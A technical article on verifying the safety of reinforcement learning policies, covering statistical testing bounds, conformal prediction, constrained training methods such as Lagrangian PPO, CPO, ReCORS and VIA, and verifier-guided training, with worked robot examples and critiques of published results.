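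The length of the history is also a problem, because a proof for histories of ten observations doesn't cover histories of eleven. With a finite horizon H, there are at most H lengths to check. But each observation adds inputs to the verification problem, so the last decisions of an episode are the hardest to verify.

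## What can be guaranteed when the dynamics are unknown?

The methods for finite and continuous models need the transition probabilities, or at least a function that gives the next state. Often neither is known, but a tester can still run the policy, record its costs, and use statistics to derive a guarantee that holds with a stated confidence.

### Bounding an expected cost by testing

Suppose a tester runs k independent episodes with a fixed policy, and the total cost of an episode always lies between a and b. Let M be the average of the k recorded totals and E[C] the true expected cost. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the chance that the average is misleadingly low:

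Pr(E[C] ≥ M + ε) ≤ exp(−2kε² / (b − a)²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to an accepted error probability δ gives the number of episodes:

k = (b − a)² · ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

The delivery robot makes three trips with at most one intrusion each, so its episode cost lies between 0 and 3. For an error of ε = 0.05 and a one-sided confidence of 95%, the formula gives 9 · 2.996 / 0.005, or 5,393 episodes after rounding up. The tester can then claim that the expected number of intrusions per episode is at most M + 0.05, and this procedure leads to a false claim at most 5% of the time.

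Battery use also lies between 0 and 3, and the same episodes can provide both averages. But if each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be up to 10%. Allowing 2.5% for each keeps the joint confidence at 95% and raises the number of episodes to 6,640.

To show that the robot meets its intrusion limit of 0.15 with ε = 0.05, the tester must observe an average of 0.10 or less. Policy A, whose true value is exactly 0.15, would almost never pass. The robot that takes the short route once has a true value of 0.10 and would fail about half the time. With 8,426 episodes, ε falls to 0.04, and this robot would nearly always pass. A policy with some margin below its limit is therefore much easier to verify by testing.

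*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) obtains the upper end of the range by multiplying the highest cost of a step by the number of steps. This range is very wide for long episodes. If each of 1,000 steps can cost 1, then 100 test episodes give an error of about 122, which is too large to check a limit of 25. Reducing the error to 5 takes about 60,000 episodes.

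When the number of episodes is fixed, Budde and colleagues recommend the *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality*, which bounds the whole distribution of the cost. In effect, the tester takes a small fraction of the episodes with the lowest costs and treats each as if it had the highest possible cost. Under policy A, those episodes used one unit of battery, so this adds two units to each instead of three, and the error shrinks by a third. The error for intrusions doesn't shrink, because most episodes have none.

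The confidence interval in most statistics textbooks, which relies on the normal distribution, can fail badly. Budde and colleagues tested it on a model in which an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 dominates the expected value. With 500 runs, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only about 39% of the time, because 500 runs miss the rare outcome 61% of the time and a sample without it shows misleadingly little variation. Of ten tools that let the user choose the precision of an estimated probability, only two used a provably sound method by default.

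### Rare violations

For a rare harm, the tester can look for any violation at all. If the violation probability is p, then n independent episodes contain no violation with probability (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, this has to be at most 0.05 when p = 0.0001:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999), which gives 29,956 episodes

All of them must be free of violations. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 150 million episodes for the same precision, because it doesn't account for how little a rare event varies from sample to sample. The calculation above is the simplest case of the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, an exact method that Budde and colleagues recommend for estimating probabilities.

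A test that allows one violation needs about 47,400 episodes, and the tester must decide to allow it in advance. Suppose someone plans 29,956 episodes, sees one violation, and extends the test to 47,400. A policy with a violation probability of exactly 1 in 10,000 would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because the extension adds a second way to pass.

### What these bounds assume

The tester doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, but they and the distribution of starting states must be the same in testing as in use. If people cross the robot's short route more often in December than in the test period, the earlier bound no longer applies. A simulator can easily produce 30,000 episodes, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulated system.

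The independence assumption can fail too. Thirty thousand episodes from one quiet week may all share the same staff, lighting and floor conditions, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent episodes would.

The policy has to stay fixed, and the tester must not reuse episodes that helped to train or select it. Suppose a designer tests 20 policies with a test that has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe policy. If all 20 are unsafe and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Dividing the 5% by 20 for each test keeps that overall chance to at most 5%. For the robot's intrusion limit, this stricter test requires 10,785 episodes per policy, twice as many as when testing a single policy. Alternatively, the designer can choose a policy using one set of episodes and test only that policy on a fresh set.

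A similar problem arises when a tester checks the result after every episode and stops as soon as it looks good enough. Budde and colleagues point out that this usually makes a sound interval unsound.

### Bayesian model checking

*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, by Lenz Belzner and Martin Wirsing, describes a different way to express confidence. The designer specifies a condition that must hold in every state of an episode, a required probability p_req that an episode satisfies it, and a required confidence c_req. Each state that breaks the condition adds to the episode's cost, so an episode satisfies the condition exactly when its total cost is zero.

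To check a finished policy, the program runs episodes and counts s satisfactions and v violations. It starts by treating every satisfaction probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After the observations, the plausible values follow a *Beta distribution* with parameters s + 1 and v + 1, which becomes narrower as evidence accumulates. The confidence c_sat is the share of this distribution that lies above p_req. After each episode there are three possibilities:

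- If c_sat is at least c_req, the program accepts the policy.
- If 1 − c_sat is at least c_req, it rejects the policy.
- Otherwise it runs another episode.

One of the experiments uses p_req = 0.85 and c_req = 0.98. With these values, 24 episodes without a violation are enough for acceptance, while violations in both of the first two episodes lead to rejection.

This confidence holds on average over many policies whose satisfaction probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas the 95% in Hoeffding's inequality holds for each policy. Belzner and Wirsing want the rates of false acceptance and false rejection to stay below 1 − c_req, here 2%, but an individual policy can exceed that limit. For example, a policy that satisfies the condition in just under 85% of episodes gets through the first 24 without a violation about 2% of the time, which already uses up the permitted error. It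 can next be accepted after 36 episodes with one violation, and by then its rate of false acceptance is about 3.2%.

The same confidence guides training. The algorithm, SNES, makes 20 slightly altered copies of a network, runs an episode with each, and moves the weights towards the copies that did well. Only the cost counts until c_sat exceeds c_req. The reward then gains influence, and at a confidence of 0.99 the two count equally. The episodes come from a policy that keeps changing, so Belzner and Wirsing advise caution about the confidence computed during training and rely on a separate check of the fixed policy.

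Their experiments, from 2020, used networks with a single hidden layer of 32 neurons. In Particle Dance, an agent follows a randomly moving particle as closely as it can, and at least 85% of episodes must have no more than one collision, or no more than four in a second version. The trained policies ended up slightly above 85%, but training sometimes still produced policies that broke the requirement, since staying close earns more reward. The network also didn't receive the number of collisions so far, although the requirement depended on it. In Obstacle Run, on a grid of 25 squares, the policies easily exceeded the required 90%, because reaching the target quickly earned more reward and left less time for collisions.

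Belzner and Wirsing also tried a version of SNES that used the observed share of satisfactory episodes without considering confidence. In Particle Dance, this version satisfied the requirement by a wider margin than necessary and earned less reward. They had no proof that SNES converges to a good policy.

### Conformal prediction

Another approach is to learn a model of the dynamics and then measure how wrong it is. *Conformal prediction* does this without assumptions about the form of the model or the distribution of its errors. The usual version, *split conformal prediction*, trains the model on one set of data and measures its errors on a separate calibration set.

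Suppose a model predicts where a robot will be after one step, and 99 calibration runs give 99 prediction errors. For 90% coverage, the tester takes the 90th smallest error, q. If the next run comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the robot's true position is within q of the prediction with a probability of at least 90%. For n calibration runs and a permitted failure rate α, the rank of q is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

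The argument requires the runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Whole episodes are exchangeable if they are independent and use the same policy, but successive steps of one episode are not, because each depends on the one before.

To cover all K steps of an episode at once, the tester can make a separate region for each step and allow each a failure rate of α/K. With α = 0.1 and K = 50, each region needs 99.8% coverage. With 1,000 calibration episodes, each region's size is the second-largest error observed at that step. For episodes longer than 100 steps, 1,000 calibration episodes are too few to give a finite region.

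Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid this by giving each episode a single score:

R = max(w_1R_1, …, w_KR_K)

Here R_t is the prediction error at step t and w_t is a weight. Conformal prediction gives one threshold q for R, and the region at step t has radius q/w_t. With equal weights, the large errors at the last steps would make all the regions large. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore use part of the calibration data to find weights that keep the regions small, and the rest to compute q.

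According to *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026), such work typically uses conformal prediction as a calibration layer, to determine how much to enlarge a reachable set produced by another method.

### How ReCORS works

Ma and colleagues combine these ideas in ReCORS, a method that trains a policy together with a model of the dynamics and then verifies the result. They define the task as

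(S, A, P, ρ, r, h, K, γ)

S, A, P and ρ have the same meaning as in a CMDP, r is the reward, K is the horizon and γ is the discount factor for the reward. The cost h(s) is a list of m numbers, one for each safety constraint, such as one for each obstacle. A state is safe if none of them is positive. The problem is to maximise the expected reward subject to

Pr(s_t is safe for every t from 0 to K) ≥ 1 − ζ

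This constraint is non-additive because one unsafe step makes the whole episode unsafe, and ReCORS doesn't convert it into a cost counted once per episode.

To verify a policy, ReCORS starts from a sampled state s_0 and uses the learned model to predict the next K states. The conformal region around each prediction serves as the reachable set for that step. If none of these regions contains an unsafe state, s_0 passes. The regions allow for randomness in the environment and errors in the model, since both make the real state differ from the prediction.

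Training begins with a dynamics model learned from random actions. Each round then has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect new episodes.
2. Improve the dynamics model on these episodes, with extra weight on the state variables that matter most for safety.
3. Update the critic, a network that predicts future reward.
4. Update the policy together with another network that estimates the size of the conformal regions.

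The last update aims for a high reward, regions that are small but still cover enough of the observed states, and a predicted path whose regions stay away from unsafe states. Counting the states inside a region gives no gradient, so ReCORS uses a smooth approximation. The horizon starts short and grows by one step whenever every training start passes with sufficient coverage, or after a fixed number of rounds if that doesn't happen. The final verification uses thresholds from a proper calibration set instead of relying on the size-estimating network.

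### Seven environments and five baselines

| Environment | What counts as unsafe |
|---|---|
| CartPole | pole leans more than 0.2 radians, or cart is more than 2.4 m from the centre |
| Lane following | car is more than 0.7 m from the lane centre, or points more than 45° off |
| 2D quadrotor | drone leaves its area, tilts more than 60° or gets too close to an obstacle |
| 3D quadrotor | the same, with a tilt limit of 72° |
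| CarGoal | car enters a hazard or hits a fragile object |
| HalfCheetah | running robot exceeds a speed limit |
| 2D quadrotor with moving obstacles | drone gets within a distance of 0.5 of the nearest obstacle |

The baselines were Lagrangian PPO; PCPO, which projects each update back towards the cost limit; CRPO, which switches between raising reward and lowering cost; P3O, which adds a penalty to PPO; and RESPO, which learns to estimate whether a state will lead to a violation. Ma and colleagues used 1,000 calibration episodes and 2,000 further starts for verification.

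In CartPole, where each step lasts 0.05 seconds, no baseline had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps (one second), while ReCORS guaranteed safety with high probability for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds). ReCORS also had the best guarantees in most of the other environments. However, the baselines were not trained for this kind of verification, and a weak guarantee can result from an inaccurate dynamics model as well as from an unsafe policy.

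The exceptions were the 2D and 3D drone tasks, where RESPO and CRPO had guarantees about as long as those of ReCORS because their drones had learned to stay more or less in place, earning almost no reward. RESPO did the same in the task with moving obstacles. ReCORS earned much more with comparable guarantees. In HalfCheetah, Lagrangian PPO and CRPO earned more than ReCORS, but with much weaker guarantees.

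Ma and colleagues also ran the policies for far longer than they could verify. ReCORS had few unsafe steps and either did far better than the baselines or about matched the best one. These runs are evidence that its policies are safe in practice, but they aren't part of the guarantee.

Surprisingly, the weighted score gave about the same guarantee as separate regions for each step in most tasks, and a worse one in the 2D quadrotor task. Ma and colleagues attribute this to prediction errors that stayed similar throughout an episode.

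### What the theorem gives

Let N be the number of sampled starts and V the set of those that pass. Theorem 1 gives this lower bound on the probability Σ that an episode is safe:

Σ ≥ ( |V|/N − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)) ) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

The square root is the Hoeffding error for estimating the share of starts that would pass. With N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05 it is 0.030. If all 2,000 starts pass and α = 0.1, the bound is

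(1 − 0.030) · 0.9 · 0.95 ≈ 0.83

So the best possible result with these settings still allows about one unsafe episode in six. More starts would help little, since the bound can't exceed 0.9 · 0.95 = 0.855. A stronger guarantee needs a smaller α, which makes the regions larger, so fewer starts would pass.

The last factor, 1 − δ, is questionable. The Hoeffding step comes from *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which verifies controllers that use camera images. In that paper, 1 − δ is the confidence with which the bound holds and doesn't multiply the bound. That seems right, because an unlucky sample can contain only starts that pass even if half of all starts would fail, and reducing the result by 5% doesn't correct for that. Without the factor, the bound is 0.87, with 95% confidence.

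Direct testing could give a much stronger result. The calibration episodes are real runs of the policy, so if none of the 1,000 contained a violation, the calculation for rare harm would show with 95% confidence that at least 99.7% of episodes are safe. The conformal regions are useful because they show how close each predicted path comes to danger and give training something to improve before any violation occurs.

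### Average coverage and coverage from every start

The proof of Theorem 1 requires that, from every fixed starting state, the real trajectory stays inside its regions with probability at least 1 − α. Split conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states, which is called *marginal coverage*.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the difference with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of all patients and still be wrong for every patient under 25. In CartPole, the simulated dynamics and the policy are deterministic, so once the regions are fixed, each start is either always covered or never covered. An average coverage of 90% then means that one start in ten is never covered.

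More calibration data doesn't solve this. Barber and colleagues restate a proof that no method can guarantee coverage at every point, for every possible distribution, unless its regions have infinite size on average. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) also calls this guarantee impossible in general without additional assumptions. A weaker aim is to cover every sufficiently large group. An average coverage of 99.5% is enough to guarantee 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of the starts, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can give this group guarantee with substantially smaller regions.

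The gap can make the theorem's bound too high. Suppose half of all starts pass the check, but from some of these, which make up a tenth of all starts, the model is wrong and the robot crashes. The regions cover the trajectories from all the other starts, so the average coverage is 90%. If every start that fails the check also leads to a crash, 40% of episodes are safe. The theorem's bound is the product of the two shares, 0.5 · 0.9 = 45%.

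Subtraction corrects the bound. An episode is safe if its start passes and its trajectory stays inside the regions. If a share x of starts pass and a share α of trajectories leave their regions, both conditions hold with probability at least x − α. Here that is 0.4, the correct value. This argument requires only average coverage.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set may give somewhat less. Cleaveland and colleagues note that the actual coverage follows a Beta distribution, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that it concentrates at or above the target as the set grows. Ma and colleagues had 900 calibration episodes left after choosing the weights, enough for coverage of at least about 88% with 97.5% confidence.

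Combining this with the Hoeffding error of 0.030, which also holds with a one-sided confidence of 97.5%, gives a bound with a joint confidence of 95%:

| Starts that pass | Theorem 1 as stated | With average coverage only |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.35 |

When every start passes, the theorem's figure of 0.83 is therefore conservative, because the unnecessary factor of 0.95 more than offsets the missing coverage. When fewer than about 86% pass, the figure is too high. The corrected approach still gives a guarantee, but only about episodes with randomly drawn starts, so an operator can't use it to conclude that the next episode, from a known position, is safe with a probability of 85%.

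### Guarantees before the first run

All of these methods require running the policy first. Outside a simulator, a policy with a 1% violation probability would probably cause an accident within the first few hundred test episodes. Vignola and colleagues point out that nobody can certify any policy as safe in advance without assumptions about the structure of the unknown dynamics.

They assume normally distributed disturbances and an initial model whose error has a known bound B, in a measure that takes into account both how large the error is and how sharply it varies. Their algorithm draws many possible versions of the dynamics and requires the policy to meet a tightened limit on expected cost in each. With enough versions, at least one is likely to be close to the truth. For n state variables and a confidence of 1 − δ, a sufficient number is

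ln(δ) / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

where φ is a positive number that grows as "close" becomes stricter. Even if φ were zero, B = 2 and a confidence of 95% would require about 8,900 versions for four state variables and about 1.5 billion for ten. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough to get safe policies in practice, but with fewer versions the proof no longer applies.

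## Do policies trained under cost limits pass verification?

Training under cost limits is meant to produce a feasible policy but doesn't prove that the policy is feasible. In the published tests, few of the resulting policies passed a check that had to hold for every input or every starting state. Policies did better when the verifier was used during training.

### Lagrangian training

The most common method looks for the right Lagrange multipliers, or prices, by trial and error while the policy learns. Each round has three steps:

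1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the reward and each cost.
2. Change the network's weights to increase the reward minus the priced costs, J_R − λ_1 · J_C1 − … − λ_m · J_Cm. At fixed prices, an ordinary algorithm such as PPO can do this.
3. Raise the price of each cost that exceeded its limit, and lower the price of each cost that stayed below it:

λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + η · (M_i − d_i))

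Here M_i is the average of cost i in the batch and η is the step size. The Lagrange multiplier can't fall below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward the policy for incurring the cost.

Suppose the delivery robot has a price on intrusions only, η is 100, and step 2 always finds the best policy at the current price:

| Round | Price | Best policy | Intrusions | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
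| 1 | 0 | always short | 0.3 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | always short | 0.3 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | always short | 0.3 | 45 |
| 4 | 45 | always long | 0 | 30 |
| 5 | 30 | always short | 0.3 | 45 |

The last two rounds then repeat forever. Their policies average 0.15 intrusions per episode, exactly the limit, but a designer who stops the training gets only one of them, which either causes twice the permitted number of intrusions or breaks the battery limit. Tossing a coin to choose between the two networks before each episode would give the right averages, but this is the same as using policy C.

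Training in this example still fails to settle if the policy changes gradually, as it does in real training, instead of jumping to the best one. If each round moves x, the expected number of short routes, slightly in the direction that improves the blended score, x and the Lagrange multiplier keep circling around 1.5 and 40. The circles would shrink if each additional short route earned less than the one before.

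### Constrained policy optimisation

Before each update, constrained policy optimization (CPO) uses recent episodes to estimate how small changes in the policy's weights would affect the reward and each cost. It then picks the change with the largest predicted gain in reward that keeps the predicted costs within their limits and the new policy close to the old one, since the predictions are reliable only nearby. If the policy is already over a limit and no change that small would fix that, CPO takes a step that lowers the cost. It does not carry a Lagrange multiplier over from one update to the next.

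Suppose the robot's policy has x = 1.4 and one update can change x by at most 0.2. Lagrangian training with a Lagrange multiplier below 40 would move to 1.6 and correct the error later. CPO would stop at 1.5, where the predicted cost reaches the limit.

The prediction is exact here because intrusions are proportional to x. The cost of a real network isn't a linear function of its weights, so an update can overshoot. Later methods such as PCPO and FOCOPS simplify the update, but He and colleagues point out that these methods also limit only the expected cost.

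### Why the final policy may not be feasible

Both methods estimate costs from a limited number of episodes. A robot that takes the short route two-thirds of the time and the long route otherwise causes 0.2 intrusions per episode on average, which is over the limit of 0.15. But in batches of 70 episodes, the number that He and colleagues use per round, about one batch in six would average 0.15 or less. The penalty on intrusions would then fall or stay the same when it should rise.

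The networks introduce further errors. Many algorithms update the policy using a critic's predictions of future reward or cost. If the critic underestimates the cost in some situation, the update can make the policy worse there. Training may also settle on a policy network that no small change improves, although a much better policy exists.

Corsi argues that numerical training yields only an approximately optimal policy, which can't be guaranteed to meet the requirements. A suboptimal policy can still be feasible, however, such as that of a robot that takes the short route once and the long route twice. But nothing in the training procedure ensures that the final policy is feasible.

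### Selecting policies with a verifier

Corsi's solution divides the requirements into *soft constraints*, which the policy may break up to a limit, and *hard constraints*, which it must never break. Training deals with the soft constraints, and a verifier checks the hard ones afterwards.

For a small wheeled robot, the soft constraints were rules against turning back and forth, turning more than 180 degrees, and turning away from a target when the path to it was clear. Policies trained without these rules broke them about 13, 3 and 17 times per episode, respectively. Lagrangian training with one cost per rule removed almost all the violations, and the success rate rose from about 87% to 95%. The rules save time and energy, so in this case following them was compatible with doing the task well.

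The hard constraints included never driving into an obstacle when another direction was free. Corsi notes that even policies that never collided in tests could fail a check of these constraints in unusual situations. A designer could pause training repeatedly to verify the policy and stop once it passes, but Corsi prefers to save many good policies and verify them at the end, because the pauses take time.

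Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, applied this procedure to a simulated capsule that travels through the colon. The network's input is the camera image, reduced to a 4 × 4 grid of brightness values. A bright area usually means the wall is close. The network can steer the capsule up, down, left or right, or keep it straight.

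They compared plain PPO with Lagrangian PPO. Both subtracted a small penalty from the reward for touching the wall, and the Lagrangian version also limited the number of steps in contact with it to 500 per episode. Out of 5,000 trained policies, they selected 300 for each method, based on success rate and number of collisions. The verifier VeriNet then checked four properties. If the squares along one edge of the image are bright (0.8 to 1) and the others are darker (0 to 0.6), the capsule must not steer towards that edge. These are the numbers of policies, out of 300:

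| | Plain PPO | Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Steers up towards a wall | 300 | 221 |
| Steers down towards a wall | 246 | 198 |
| Steers left towards a wall | 80 | 53 |
| Steers right towards a wall | 167 | 161 |
| Passes all four checks | 0 | 3 |

The training cost counted contact with the wall, while the properties concern single decisions in response to brightness. Lagrangian PPO therefore hadn't trained on the quantity the verifier measured, which makes its lower failure counts good evidence that a cost limit can help. But the effect was uneven and almost absent for steering right. The three policies that passed everything are weaker evidence, because a difference of three to none could easily be due to chance.

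If the results of the four checks were independent, about ten of the Lagrangian policies should have passed all four. Perhaps some policies avoided one wrong direction by favouring another.

Passing didn't require giving up performance. Corsi and colleagues used one of the three policies in their navigation tests, where it reached the end of all four colon models. They call the three policies "completely safe", which is too strong. The proofs don't cover an image with a brightness of 0.7 along one edge, or one with two bright edges. They also don't show that the capsule never touches the wall, or that it meets the limit of 500.

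### VIA

When nearly every policy fails, a pass-or-fail check can't distinguish a slightly flawed policy from a bad one, so He and colleagues measure how often a policy passes. Their method, VIA, trains a wheeled robot to reach a goal in an arena with eight cylindrical obstacles, then computes what the robot's network could do if its sensor readings were slightly wrong.

The robot incurs a cost within the danger distance of 0.5 m, and the collision distance is 0.4 m, so it can learn from near misses. VIA is designed to keep the CVaR of the episode cost, here the average over the worst tenth of episodes, at or below 10.

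Its training is based on TD3, an algorithm that learns a deterministic policy and reuses experience from earlier rounds. VIA adds:

- an estimate u of the cost that only a tenth of episodes reach. After each round, u rises if more than a tenth reached it and falls if fewer did.
- an extra input for the network, a cost budget that starts at u and shrinks whenever the robot incurs a cost.
- a critic that predicts the distribution of future cost instead of just its mean. The policy update uses the average of the predictions at or above the remaining budget.
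- a Lagrange multiplier that sets the price of this average.

The rule for the multiplier seems too weak. It raises the multiplier when u plus the average episode cost exceeds 10, not when the CVaR does. Suppose a policy has a cost of 100 in 5% of episodes and none in the rest. Then u is close to 0 and the average is 5, so the multiplier falls even though the CVaR is 50. He and colleagues chose the measured average because their critic also learns from the experience of older policies, which makes it less reliable. The tail still affects the policy update while the multiplier is positive, but this rule doesn't enforce the CVaR limit. They report average costs but not the CVaR.

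### How VIA checks a trained policy

The tool POLAR bounds the actions the network could choose if each input were off by up to 0.01. It describes each neuron's value with a *Taylor model*, which is a polynomial in the input errors plus an interval that covers whatever the polynomial misses. Linear bounds work similarly, but a polynomial can follow a curved function more closely than a straight line can. POLAR then gives guaranteed ranges for the robot's forward speed and turning speed.

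He and colleagues then take the lowest, middle and highest value of each speed and simulate all nine combinations for one control interval. A state passes if none of them brings the robot within 0.4 m of an obstacle. The *safety rate* is the share of visited states that pass. They acknowledge that they prove only the ranges of actions. The collision check tests a sample of actions one step at a time, so it doesn't prove that the robot is safe over a whole episode.

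The check also keeps the budget input at its starting value, but during an episode VIA divides the remaining budget by 0.99 at every step. After 90 steps without any cost, the budget is about 2.5 times its starting value. The bounds for later steps therefore apply to a different input from the one the network receives.

### Results for seven methods

TD3 and its successor TD7 have no cost limit. SAC-Lagrangian and RCPO limit the expected cost with a Lagrange multiplier, and WCSAC and CVaR-CPO limit the CVaR. He and colleagues rebuilt the constrained baselines on TD3 to make the comparison fair. The table lists the methods by their safety rate over all visited states. All values except the average cost are percentages, and the figures after ± are standard deviations across training runs:

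| Method | Safety rate, all states | Safety rate, collision episodes | Safety rate, successful episodes | Average cost | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIA | 99.1 ± 0.6 | 94.4 ± 0.2 | 99.6 ± 0.6 | 1.52 ± 1.53 | 1.7 ± 4.9 | 98.3 ± 4.9 |
| TD3 | 98.4 ± 0.8 | 85.2 ± 5.3 | 98.9 ± 1.3 | – | 15.0 ± 7.6 | 76.7 ± 4.7 |
| RCPO | 97.4 ± 0.3 | 91.7 ± 0.2 | 98.5 ± 0.3 | 1.17 ± 1.46 | 4.0 ± 4.9 | 90.0 ± 8.9 |
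| WCSAC | 95.6 ± 1.7 | 88.1 ± 4.4 | 97.5 ± 0.7 | 1.79 ± 4.29 | 12.0 ± 7.5 | 88.0 ± 7.5 |
| TD7 | 95.1 ± 1.0 | 84.7 ± 3.2 | 97.3 ± 0.3 | – | 12.0 ± 7.5 | 78.0 ± 7.5 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 94.3 ± 2.5 | 86.4 ± 4.8 | 97.4 ± 2.4 | 3.52 ± 6.42 | 36.0 ± 4.9 | 64.0 ± 4.9 |
| CVaR-CPO | 94.1 ± 1.5 | 87.2 ± 2.7 | 96.5 ± 1.9 | 3.22 ± 3.16 | 24.0 ± 4.9 | 76.0 ± 4.9 |

VIA had the highest success rate and the highest safety rate, 99.1%. RCPO had the lowest average cost, 1.17, but its safety rate was 97.4%. The safety rates differ clearly, but the average costs vary so much between runs that RCPO's true average may not be lower than VIA's. Each method had only five runs, each with ten test routes.

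TD3, trained without a cost limit, had a safety rate of 98.4%, higher than all four constrained baselines. A cost limit alone therefore didn't make policies easier to verify. Part of TD3's high rate may come from episodes that ran out of time, which made up about 8% of its episodes. A robot that stays in a safe place for 300 steps adds more than three times as many passing states as a normal run of about 90 steps. But TD3 also beat these baselines when only successful episodes were counted. Episodes that ended in a collision were the only kind in which all the constrained methods did better than TD3 and TD7.

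VIA's focus on the worst episodes doesn't fully explain its lead either. When He and colleagues averaged over the worst 90% of episodes instead of the worst 10%, making it close to an ordinary average, the safety rate was still 98.7%. With the worst 50%, it was 97.6%. The focus helped the success rate more clearly, raising it from 86% with the worst 90% of episodes to 90% with the worst 50% and 98.3% with the worst 10%.

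He et al. also ran VIA's policy on a real robot for 500 trials. The collision rate rose from 1.7% in simulation to 8% on the robot, but the safety rate barely changed, at 99.2%. They see the similar safety rate as a sign that the safety margins carry over to the real world. The results also suggest that the safety rate is a poor predictor of collisions.

Even a rate of 99.1% leaves an average of nearly one failing state per episode. The method is also limited to small networks, because the error intervals grow with network size. These networks had hidden layers of 26 neurons, and POLAR took about 2.5 seconds per state, or nearly four minutes per episode.

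### Training for a proof over K steps

A verifier can also guide training. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train controllers that are provably safe for the first K steps. They assume that the dynamics are deterministic and given by a known ReLU network. Joining this network to the policy gives a larger network that computes the next state, and chaining k copies gives a network that computes the state after k steps. Because the chain is itself a neural network, the verifier α,β-CROWN can bound its output.

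The training penalises bounds that overlap an unsafe region. If a position must stay out of an obstacle between a and b, and the verifier's bounds on it are l and u, the penalty can be

max(u − a, 0) · max(b − l, 0)

For an obstacle between 2 and 3 and position bounds of 1.5 and 2.2, the penalty is 0.2 · 1.5 = 0.3, even if the true position never exceeds 1.9. Training can reduce the penalty to zero by moving the path away from the obstacle or by changing the network so that the bounds become tighter. An ordinary cost would be zero throughout, because no episode reaches the obstacle.

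Training starts from a policy produced by a standard safe reinforcement learning algorithm. The method splits the starting region into small boxes and trains for safety after one step, then after two, and so on up to K. At each stage, the penalty covers the boxes not yet proven safe and those that came close to violating safety at earlier stages. Without the second group, the policy could lose its earlier proofs while training for the next stage.

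If some boxes still have no proof at the end, the method groups them by type of violation and trains another controller for each group. The starting state then determines which controller runs. In the hardest task, a drone moving in three dimensions, a single controller had a proof for only 74.7% of the starting region. Using several controllers extended the proof to the whole region.

Wu and colleagues compared their method with five others, including Lagrangian PPO and a version of it called PPO-PID, which changes how the price adjusts. The table shows the number of steps for which every starting state had a proof:

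| Task | Steps proved, new method | Steps proved, best baseline | Reward, new method | Reward, highest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Car among moving obstacles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| 3D drone, fixed obstacles | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

Many of the baseline policies were safe nearly all the time in simulation. With moving obstacles, the drone trained by Lagrangian PPO was safe from 99.6% of sampled starts, yet the verifier couldn't prove for any part of the starting region that the drone would stay safe for 50 steps.

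Requiring a proof to cover every starting state also makes some of the gaps look larger than they are. In lane following, a baseline called RESPO had an 80-step proof for 99.8% of the starting region, but only a seven-step proof for the whole region.

The new controllers had no violations in simulations of full 500-step episodes, but the proofs cover only the first 50 steps (one second) for the 2D drones and the first 15 steps (0.3 seconds) for the 3D drone. In CMDP terms, a 50-step proof shows that the safety cost is zero for the first tenth of the episode.

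### Training from counterexamples

*Trainify*, by Jin, Tian and colleagues, makes the policy simpler to verify by changing its input. It divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the bounds of the current box instead of the exact state, so the network must choose the same action everywhere in a box.

Each box has a single action, so the verifier can work out which boxes may follow it from the dynamics alone. Suppose a car's position is between 0 and 0.2 and its speed is between 0 and 0.02 per step. Its next position is between 0 and 0.22, so the car may stay in the same range of positions or enter the next one. Repeating this for every reachable box gives a finite model for a model checker. If a property fails, the method splits the boxes in the counterexample, retrains the network and checks again, stopping when every property holds.

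This approach can prove both that something eventually happens, such as a car reaching a hilltop, and that something never happens. The network's size hardly affects verification time. Checking the hilltop property took about 29 seconds for a network with two layers of 200 neurons, while the tool Verisig 2.0 needed 3,709 seconds for a conventionally trained network of the same size.

Across six control tasks, Trainify proved all 16 combinations of network and property that Jin and colleagues tested, with rewards about as high as those from conventional training. The stopping rule requires these proofs, so the main finding is that the loop finished in every case. For conventional networks, Verisig proved eight of the 16. Of the other eight, it didn't support six properties and couldn't decide two, so the missing proofs don't show that those networks were unsafe. Simulation found violations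 in three of the eight unproved cases. The conventional networks were trained without cost limits, so the comparison also provides little evidence about constrained methods.

### A safeguard for unproved regions

A designer can also keep a policy that fails verification and correct it while it runs with a *shield*, a program that checks each action and replaces any that would break a rule. But checking every action is slow, and most actions don't need correcting. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) use a verifier to find where the shield can be switched off.

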